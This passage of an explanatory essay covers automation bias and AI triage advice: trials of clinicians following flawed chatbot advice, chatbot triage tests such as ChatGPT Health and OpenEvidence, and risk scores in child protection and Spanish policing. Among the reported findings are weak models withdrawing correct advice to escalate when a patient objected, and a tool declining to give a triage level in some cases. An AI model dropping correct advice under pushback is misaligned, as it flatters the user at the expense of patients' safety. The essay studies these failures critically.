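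Explanations can strengthen the effect of both right and wrong advice on people without medical training. In Xu's experiment, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those figures applied to every case, explanations would improve laypeople's overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Most useful tools are right more often than that, but explanations would still leave the people who received wrong advice worse off.

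According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has also suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system arrives at it and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The trial in Pakistan is a reason not to expect too much from teaching alone. Accountability might make users check more carefully, but it could also push them towards whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards, which may be following the tool's advice.

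### Describing instead of prescribing

A tool can organise the evidence without recommending anything. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this approach in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians. They watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice described each case for 73 to 108 seconds, and participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

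Participants had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a screen collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same screen also showed a risk estimate and recommendations once the voice had finished. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant was due to receive were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
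|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the combination clearly improved on having no AI. The direct comparison between the two screens was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that prescribing worked better than describing. Neither screen changed how long people took to decide.

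Some of the improvement may have come from chance or differences between the cases, rather than from the recommendations. The two screens were identical until the voice finished, and many people settled on an answer before then. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases with a recommendation still to come and 55% in cases with information alone. The 64% is slightly too high because it leaves out a few wrong early answers that people later changed, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

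An information screen makes no recommendations, which rules out wrong ones but also means that a user whose first impression was mistaken won't get a right one. The screen can still mislead. One surgical resident worried that it might emphasise the wrong finding or play down information that nobody had supplied. The breathless man's false reading of 97% would look just as reassuring on a screen that only described him.

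### Deciding before seeing the advice

If early advice narrows the search, one remedy is for people to record their own judgement first. Many participants in the trauma experiment answered before the recommendation appeared, without being asked to. They changed only 2 of 31 correct answers when the recommendation was wrong, and only 15 of 66 wrong answers when it was right. Deciding first seems to have protected them from bad advice, but it also left 51 mistakes uncorrected.

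These counts can't show how large the effect is, because no group saw the recommendations at the start. Other research is consistent with the effect, however. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise studies in which people had to make a provisional decision or wait before seeing the AI's advice. Both methods can make people less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and users found such systems less useful.

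Asking users to give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation takes time, which matters more in an emergency department than in most offices. In one experiment, people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. The participants were not experts in the task, so the result may not apply to triage nurses, who often form an impression within seconds and would need only a moment to enter it.

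Deciding first might also help staff keep the skills they need to check a tool. Sánchez cites a Polish study of colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI. They found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If it does reflect lost skill, regular practice without the tool would be worth a little extra time.

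### Friction in the right place

Friction is an added step that users must complete before they can accept advice, such as confirming a reading or giving a reason. Mastrianni and colleagues mention ophthalmologists who disliked a system because it added work by prompting them to justify some decisions. How much such a step burdens users depends on which recommendations it applies to.

A tool might make 1,000 recommendations to leave a patient in the queue, 20 of them wrong. A 30-second check on each recommendation might lead nurses to catch 4 more of the 20 emergencies but also to escalate 50 of the other 980 patients needlessly. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation, catching those 4 emergencies is equivalent to avoiding 80 needless escalations, which outweighs the 50 that the check causes. The check also takes more than eight hours of nursing time, so it is worthwhile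 only if that time is worth less than avoiding about 30 needless escalations.

Now suppose nurses had to make the same check before accepting any of 1,000 recommendations to give a bed, 200 of which are for emergencies. If the extra step led them to reject 5% of the recommendations at random, they would send 10 emergencies to the queue and avoid 40 needless escalations. The delayed emergencies would add 200 units of harm, while avoiding the escalations would prevent only 40. These figures are invented, but the two cases differ because some errors do more harm than others. A triage tool should therefore make it easy to accept advice to escalate and slightly harder to accept advice to wait.

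The check could be more selective if the nurse entered her own triage level before seeing the tool's. The software would then prompt a check only if the tool's level was less urgent than hers, and her level would stand until she had finished the check. For the breathless man, she would enter level 2, see the tool's level 4 and measure his oxygen again. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, and it would not help if the nurse had also underestimated how urgent his case was.

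### Baseline accuracy and a traffic light

The group that ran the trial in Pakistan also ran the most direct test of a remedy, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians could again choose whether to consult the recommendations.

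Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to set realistic expectations. For each case, this group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These were meant to direct attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

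Physicians who saw the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning. The 95% interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small. The 7.6-point gain is about half of the loss in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over sound and flawed recommendations. A red light could improve a physician's answer when the recommendation was flawed but worsen it when the recommendation was sound. Half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, so the lights had many more chances to help than they would have in ordinary use. If only 5 in 100 recommendations were wrong, the lights could prevent four errors by exposing bad advice but cause five by casting doubt on good advice, and so do more harm than good.

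The physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the lights together, so the overall result can't show which one helped. The lights probably mattered more, because the accuracy figure is the same for every patient and can't show which recommendation is wrong. Looking at a light takes a second or two, but the physician then has to spend time checking the doubtful cases, and the hospital has to run three more models on every case.

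The method may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. If researchers alter a correct recommendation, the three other models may well detect that it no longer matches the vignette, but they may make the same errors as the model they are checking if they were trained on similar text. Like the ensembles described earlier, they would also share any error in the patient's data, so advice based on the neighbour's oxygen reading could still get a green light.

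## Triage advice from chatbots

Suppose the breathless man is still at home and writes to a chatbot, "Had a cough for days and I'm a bit wheezy. Should I see someone?" A hospital tool has a column for oxygen saturation and can at least record when it is blank, but a chatbot built on a language model has only what the man thinks to mention. No nurse is there to notice that his lips are blue, and he may not have noticed himself.

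The reply will probably be fluent and well organised whether the model was given a full history or only those two sentences, so patients can't tell from its style how little information it was based on. In the trials described earlier, physicians often followed flawed advice from ChatGPT, and most patients have far less medical knowledge with which to check such advice.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% (about 13% of all US adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

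### What the patient leaves out

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models are not yet safe for this kind of triage. In their example, a woman of 41 tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds or that it was the worst of her life, both of which suggest bleeding around the brain. The chatbot makes no mistake about what she wrote, but it doesn't ask how quickly the pain came on or how bad it was. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and advises routine follow-up.

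The missing skill, called "reasoning from silence", is recognising that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it. A model without this skill treats an unmentioned danger sign as absent, much as the hospital software treated the unticked asthma box as a "no".

In an invented example, 10 of every 100 people who send a message like the man's need urgent treatment. Shaking chills affect 6 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, but only a third of the people with chills mention them. Of the 95 people who don't mention chills, 8 need urgent treatment, a risk of 8.4%. A model that treats an unmentioned symptom as absent would instead use the risk for people without chills, which is 4 in 85, or 4.7%. That is just below the 4.8% threshold from the earlier examples, so the man would stay at home when his case should be escalated. If the chatbot asked him about chills, his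 risk would be 40% after a "yes" and 4.7% after a "no".

The best evidence that models fail to identify cases they cannot yet decide comes from a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, which Sivanathan and colleagues cite. When the history was cut from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases the model identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get longer.

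Sivanathan and colleagues blame the way developers train these models. Developers first train a model to predict the most probable continuation of a text, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Neither stage penalises a missed brain haemorrhage more than an unnecessary scan. This explains why caution might not appear by itself, but developers may still be able to add it. In another study they cite, with 13,917 people, chatbots that worked through a systematic symptom interview before suggesting a diagnosis did better than chatbots that let the user lead. But the questions have to be good, because in a further study, prompting a model simply to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

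### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added results such as vital signs and blood tests.

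They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which made 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care, and whether friends or relatives had played the symptoms down. Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters:

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home |
| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks |
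| C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours |
| D | Go to the emergency department now |

ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter, even when it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians had already agreed on the answers. Half of the vignettes had one correct triage level, and the other half were "edge cases" in which either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

In the headline result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All 64 answers were to variants of only four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis.

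| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health chose C in all 33. One of the journal's reviewers told Ramaswamy and colleagues that the 16 variants hardly affected the answers, so the 960 prompts were not 960 separate tests. For the same reason, the 51.6% figure is weak evidence about emergencies in general. On 27 January the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers.

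The asthma patient, who resembles the breathless man, is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, but can still speak in full sentences. In the version with results, oxygen saturation is 93–94%, the breathing rate is 22 and the pulse is 102. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Under the ESI, the pulse and the breathing rate would each prompt a nurse to consider level 2. On the Manchester chart for breathless adults, that oxygen saturation means care within 60 minutes. Both scales are for people who have already reached a hospital, but 60 minutes is still much sooner than 24–48 hours.

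Missing data made ChatGPT Health more cautious about mild illness. For patients who could stay at home, it over-triaged in 95.3% of answers when it had only their symptoms, compared with 34.4% when it also had results. Over-triage usually meant advice such as booking a doctor's appointment, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

The emergencies showed no such pattern. ChatGPT Health missed 56.2% of them when the vignette included test results and 46.9% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In ketoacidosis cases, it sometimes cited the patient's normal potassium as reassuring, which it could not do when the vignette gave no blood tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that 51.6% is probably a lower bound on the real error rate because real patients give less complete information, but their results for emergencies give that argument little support.

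### Reassuring relatives and stated confidence

In edge cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice more often when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. Its recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 13.3% of cases with such a statement and 3.3% without one. The danger to patients is less clear. Only 21 of the 40 changes across both groups were towards less urgent care. Two levels of urgency were acceptable in each of these cases, so different advice could still be reasonable, and only 3 of 480 answers were below the acceptable range. Among patients who clearly needed care within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though the difference may be due to chance.

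Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked ChatGPT Health to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The ratings averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Both figures are close to its overall accuracy of about 81%, so its stated confidence was roughly right on average, but it was a poor guide to which answers were correct. If both sets of ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random correct answer would have a higher rating than a random wrong one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

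Even that small difference came mostly from some vignettes being easier than others. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were correct. A patient who saw "78% confident" would therefore learn almost nothing about whether to trust that answer.

ChatGPT Health's separate safeguard, a "Help is available" banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, was just as hard to interpret. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results did not change the patient's risk.

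Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study team's press release, describes the alert banners as inverted, appearing more reliably when risk was lower. The counts only weakly support this description. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method, 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to a patient with passive thoughts. Each of these totals depends on a single scenario, so the firmer conclusion is that nobody could predict when the banner would appear.

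### Six models and four ways of asking

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of the 51.6% came from the way the test asked its questions. In an early version of the paper, they used their own 17 scenarios, and models scored 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and 63.6% with exam-style prompts. They took this to mean that natural conversation improved triage. The latest version adds a closer replication with the original 60 vignettes, whose results pointed the other way, and they no longer defend the claim as a general one.

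The replication used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers rewrote each vignette in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. They varied the vignette's wording and the answer format separately. Two language models matched the recommendation in each free-text answer to a letter.

| Wording and answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
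|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by only a few percentage points, but under-triage on the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50%. The format's effect also depends on the case. In the earlier set of scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

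When messages used the patient's wording and the models replied in free text, all the under-triaged emergencies were rated C, but that rating doesn't show what the replies recommended. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the two judging models often rated this advice C. When the six models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D every time.

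Of the 48 free-text answers to the emergency vignettes, 34 made escalation depend on something the patient had to check, report or watch for. Across all 720 free-text answers, 60% did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these answers with a keyword search, so the figures are approximate.

This kind of answer can be a good response to missing data. The ketoacidosis advice specifies a measurement and what to do with the result, and a patient without a meter goes to hospital by default. This is much like telling the triage nurse to measure the man's oxygen and keep him at level 2 until she has the result. But the patient has to follow the plan alone while ill, and neither study tested whether patients would.

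### How far the reply goes

The replication is strong evidence against using 51.6% as a general error rate for language models. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because OpenAI does not offer it in their region. They ran only the baseline variant of each vignette. In the original study, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies in that variant, so the fair comparison with the six models' 16.7% is 25%, based on four answers.

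They also acknowledge that the models generated new answers for each format, so some of the difference between 50.0% and 20.8% may reflect different advice, not just the scoring.

The asthma patient described only by symptoms remains a problem in every format. With the original prompt, the models chose D in all 12 runs that included the readings but in only 4 of 12 without them. When they answered the patient's wording in free text, they never recommended D, although they did advise being seen within hours. The physician who checked a sample of the answers, one of the paper's authors, did not think D was the only defensible choice for somebody who could still speak in full sentences, but removing the readings still made the models' advice less cautious for the same patient.

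The same pattern appears across the free-text answers to all 60 vignettes:

| | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged | 4.7% | 14.3% |
| Over-triaged | 10.6% | 13.1% |

(These percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.)

Under-triage tripled as data became scarcer. If the models had become more cautious, most of the extra errors should have been over-triage. It may be unfair to count some of the additional under-triage against the models, because the correct answer stayed the same even after the results that had justified it were removed.

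Better instructions might help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave acceptable answers for 90.0% of the vignettes, the highest figure in the paper. This result came from a single run, and the paper doesn't report whether the gain came from the emergency vignettes.

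### The same vignettes in OpenEvidence

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves documents to support its answers. They compared its results with ChatGPT Health's results from January.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
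| With test results | 56.2% | 0% |
| With symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| With test results | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| With symptoms only | 95.3% | 78.7% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies and over-triaged only slightly more of the patients who could stay at home. So it seems to have been better at telling the two groups apart on these vignettes, not just more likely to escalate everyone. Reassuring statements from friends or relatives had no clear effect on its advice.

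The emergency figures come from only four vignettes. OpenEvidence missed 8 of 64 emergency cases, and all eight gave only symptoms and could be variants of the same vignette. Two of the researchers, Omar and Klang, also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence is intended for physicians, who could question its advice in a way most patients can't.

OpenEvidence declined to choose a triage level in 65 of the 960 answers. In all 65, it had been given only symptoms, and the patient needed only home or routine care. When it was given only the symptoms of an emergency, it always chose a level, but that level was too low in a quarter of its answers. Its refusals therefore did not prevent any missed emergencies. Jia and colleagues recommend counting refusals separately from right and wrong answers, because their effect on patients needs its own assessment.

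### Does conversation help?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the ChatGPT Health study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about the chatbot's performance in real use. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said the chatbot is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a single recommendation from a single prompt.

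The objection to the test's format is fair, because the woman with the headache needed clarifying questions and the rules prevent a chatbot from asking them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make the same criticism of their own replication, which also stopped after one answer. But the results so far on whether a conversation makes the advice safer are not very encouraging.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, showed six models conversations between nurses and patients a part at a time and had them assign an ESI level at five points in each. The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with larger mistakes counting more. Three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295 on the same conversations. All six models did better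 with completed records. The models had trouble using the patients' answers even though the nurses asked the questions.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests models in whole conversations where they have to ask the questions. Models met its triage standard in 32% to 88% of cases. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, and most problems involved patients whose urgency was hidden. This pattern is consistent with ChatGPT Health's results on textbook emergencies and asthma. Models often processed administrative requests without asking any clinical questions, even when the patient took a complicated mix of medicines.

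The weakest models sometimes recommended escalation and then withdrew the advice when the patient objected. This is more worrying than the shifts on edge cases in the ChatGPT Health test, because the withdrawn advice was correct. People reluctant to go to hospital are also the most likely to object.

General ability did not reliably predict triage performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks but only 36% of the triage checks, while Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, passed 60% of the triage checks. All three companies with models in these tests have since released newer ones, which may do better. Yang and Wu's *Decide, Ask, or Defer* tested some later models but scored their diagnoses, not the urgency of their advice.

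A chatbot that asks questions also needs a rule for when to stop. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated patients to test several health chatbots, one of which asks one to three questions before giving advice. If a patient's chest pain is still unexplained after the questions, or a medicine's dose still unknown, the expected answer is to refer the patient. This default resembles the ESI's rule for a confused patient with no known history. It limits how long the chatbot can keep asking and doesn't require the model to judge its own confidence.

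### Trials with members of the public

Unlike simulated patients, real people may misunderstand a chatbot's questions or leave the conversation early. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or another source of their choice.

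According to Sivanathan and colleagues' summary of the results, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they worked alone from the full text. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of scenarios, no better than the people who chose their own source.

Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, while the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Sivanathan and colleagues add that a model often named the right condition partway through a conversation, but the participant's final decision did not reflect it. Better questions from the chatbot would fix only the incomplete or incorrect information from participants, and patients also need replies that make the next step obvious.

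The participants worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves. A real patient knows more about how they feel, but may be frightened or too unwell to type much. Newer models are probably better at drawing out a history than those of 2024, though the earlier results suggest that this ability varies a lot between models.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises more favourable evidence from a study by Cotte and colleagues. The study compared the care people intended to seek before using an AI platform to assess their symptoms with what they intended and did afterwards. Users became less uncertain and made more appropriate decisions about care. However, the platform may not have used a language model, and a before-and-after comparison does not prove that the platform caused the changes.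 Reduced uncertainty also helps only when the advice is right, since the woman with the headache would probably have felt more certain too.

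## Child protection, policing and weather warnings compared with triage

If the breathless man follows advice to go to hospital and turns out to have a cold, he loses an evening. Because that loss is small, "when in doubt, escalate" works fairly well in medicine, at least while beds are free, but the same rule can do more harm in other fields.

| | Medical triage | Child protection | Partner violence | Weather |
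|---|---|---|---|---|
| When errors show | Within hours or days | After months, or never | Only if somebody reports a new attack | By the next morning |
| Who bears a false alarm | Other patients | The family under investigation | Other women who need police time, or a man held in jail | Whoever acts on the warning |
| Can staff learn more first? | Often within minutes | Partly, from records and calls | Yes, over a few days | Yes, by waiting for a newer forecast |
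| Conservative choice | Usually escalation | Neither choice plainly | More protection, but not automatic detention | It depends on the user's own costs |

### The Allegheny screening score

Allegheny County, which includes the American city of Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker either closes a report or "screens it in", which sends a social worker to visit the family. Callers are often vague, and the county's records on the people involved can include hundreds of items. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

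*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the score works. One model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The software ranks each estimate in twentieths, from 1 to 20, and shows the worker the highest rank for any child in the report. It shows a score only when it has enough information, as it did for 92.5% of reports. If a child's rank for removal is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

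For some time after the launch, a fault in the database queries returned zeros in place of the real values. The model could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none, much as the unticked asthma box counted as a "no". Most scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, which let them see how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

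| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All those labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Those labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown any other score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low, but worse at catching ones that were too high. Among reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw. Except at the top of the scale, they also screened in overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones, and they investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken "mandatory" label.

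The screeners gave the tool some weight. After its launch, they still screened in about 45% of all reports, but the share they screened in among reports that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

The call workers did better than clinicians in most experiments on automation bias, and working conditions probably explain much of the difference. The workers had heard the call and could still check the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

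The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a worker was right. The results of the investigations provide some evidence. Among screened-in reports with a shown score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose shown score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody investigated the reports that workers closed, so the study can't show how many children they missed. It also left out reports with no score, which would have shown how workers respond when the tool doesn't give one.

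### Why "when in doubt, investigate" is not plainly cautious

After the launch, 21% of investigations led to a new case and 23% involved a family that already had one. In the other 56%, the family had no open case and the county didn't open one. Some of these may not have been false alarms, since the family may have needed help that the county couldn't provide, but many parents presumably had to answer an official's questions about their children for no benefit.

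A needless investigation harms the family being investigated, including the child, whereas over-triage mostly harms other patients. The visit can frighten the family and may make the parents less willing to ask a school or doctor for help later. Past contact with child welfare services is also one of the model's inputs, so an investigation that finds nothing may still raise the family's score at the next call.

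If a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, an investigation is justified when the chance of serious harm that a visit would prevent is above 4.8%. A report with a 10% chance therefore warrants a visit. If a needless investigation is five times as harmful as this assumes, the threshold rises to 20%, and the county should close the same report. People who agree about the danger to the child could still disagree about which choice is cautious.

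The nurse can resolve much of her doubt about the breathless man with a harmless sensor. In child protection, the best way to find out more is usually the investigation itself, which intrudes on the family. Less intrusive steps, such as ringing the caller back or reading the older records, are therefore more useful here than in triage, even if they take an hour.

The county also can't investigate every doubtful report. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the overall share stayed at 45% because the agency already investigates as many cases as its resources allow. If so, every visit made only because the data are poor replaces another visit.

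Errors are also slow to appear, and some never do. The model is trained on removals and repeat calls, which are people's decisions and measure harm only indirectly. The data therefore record a correct prediction of removal even if the county removed the child needlessly, and a case looks like a success if a child suffers at home but nobody calls again.

### VioGén and the ratings that police can raise

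Spain's police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol for the system's latest version, police have made more than 7 million assessments of about 831,500 women with it since 2007. An officer marks each risk factor on a form as "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the software calculates a rating of low, medium, high or extreme. The software uses no machine learning, and its cut-offs stay fixed.

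The rating determines what the police must do. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes an older version in which officers discreetly checked on women with the lowest ratings from time to time. For women with the highest ratings, they provided an alarm button, tracked the man's movements or guarded the house.

The protocol handles missing information more openly than most of the medical tools described so far. Officers must try several sources, including witnesses and relatives, to limit "don't know" answers. They can redo the form for up to 72 hours before the final version goes to the court. The judge receives the answers, including every "don't know". Reviews follow within 72 hours for extreme risk, 7 days for high, 30 days for medium, and 60 or 90 days for low.

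By contrast, the police stop actively monitoring a woman's case if they can't find her for three months, whatever her rating. They must inform the court, and detectives keep looking for her, but losing contact may itself be a sign of danger.

The 2025 protocol also dropped a fifth rating, "no risk detected", because some of the women who received it were later attacked. According to ministry figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, about 8% of women with that rating reported being harmed again, compared with 14% of those rated low. Dropping the rating reduces false reassurance, but it doesn't make the software better at identifying which women are in danger.

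### What the audits could and could not establish

The Star also reports that 55 of 98 women whose killings were examined in a judicial review had one of the two lowest ratings. More recently, Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the new system because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low.

Most women in the system have low ratings, so many of the deaths will be among them even if the ratings are useful. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues report that the share of cases that ended in a killing between 2013 and 2015 ranged from 0.01% at the lowest rating to 0.32% near the top of the scale. The police also protect women with high ratings more closely, which may have prevented some deaths and made the ratings look less accurate than they were.

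In a 2017 study summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the system's own researchers scored its ability to rank cases at between 0.658 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. There is less independent evidence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes an external audit, because the ministry never took up the group's offer of an internal one. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own rating, though women with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, presents an evaluation that closed in November 2022. None of this work can show whether the new version performs better.

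A new attack enters the data only if somebody reports it. Women born abroad are over-represented among the lowest risk ratings, which the government attributes to their reporting fewer new attacks after the first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues ask whether these women are attacked less often or just go back to the police less often. Between 2015 and 2021, men killed 12.9 women who had already made a complaint per million foreign-born women, compared with 2.5 per million women born in Spain. This supports their concern but does not prove it, because foreign-born women are also more likely to make a first complaint. Comparing deaths per woman in the system would be fairer.

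The same rating can justify one response but not another. VioGén has a separate alert for cases that could end in a killing, and about 11,000 cases carried it in an average month of 2024. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that these cases would include at best 13 of the 16 women killed each year after a complaint. Jailing all the men before trial would mean about 846 detentions for each death prevented. The researchers accept closer police protection for all of these women if there are enough officers, but reject mass detention as disproportionate. The ratio is approximate because it compares a monthly caseload with yearly deaths, but even a much lower ratio would support the same conclusion.

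### An override that only goes up

Officers can raise a VioGén rating if they know of something the form leaves out, but they can't lower it. A rating can still fall at a later review if the answers change. Letting officers only raise ratings seems a natural safeguard where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, but it has two weaknesses.

The first is that officers rarely use it. Officials told the New York Times that police accept the rating about 95% of the time. Eticas gives the same figure, though The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas's report relied on limited information. An override can't help a woman if the officer sees no reason to doubt a low rating. The 95% figure is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because officers must accept a rating even if they think it is too high, and some of the accepted ratings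 may be ones they disagreed with.

The second weakness is that raised ratings take up police time, and officers can't lower other ratings to free some of it. Suppose the software gives 100 of 1,000 women a high rating, and 20 of those 100 are in serious danger. Another 27 women in serious danger are among the 900 with low ratings. Officers raise 45 of the low ratings, 9 of them for women in danger. If they could also lower ratings, they would lower 26 of the high ones, 2 of them wrongly.

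| | Upward changes only | Changes both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a high rating | 145 | 119 |
| Women in danger among them | 29 of 47 | 27 of 47 |

With enough officers, the upward-only rule is better because it covers two more women in danger. But if the police can fully protect only 119 women, under this rule they have to spread that effort over 145. Each woman then gets about 82% of full protection, and the 29 in danger together get what would have fully protected about 24. These numbers are invented, but they show that a one-way override is safest when there is spare capacity.

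Allegheny's rule is less strict, because workers can screen in any report on their own but need approval to close one labeled "mandatory". They still closed 43% of the reports that had been given that label by mistake. Under a strict one-way rule, the county would have investigated all of those families.

### Forecasts with and without a probability

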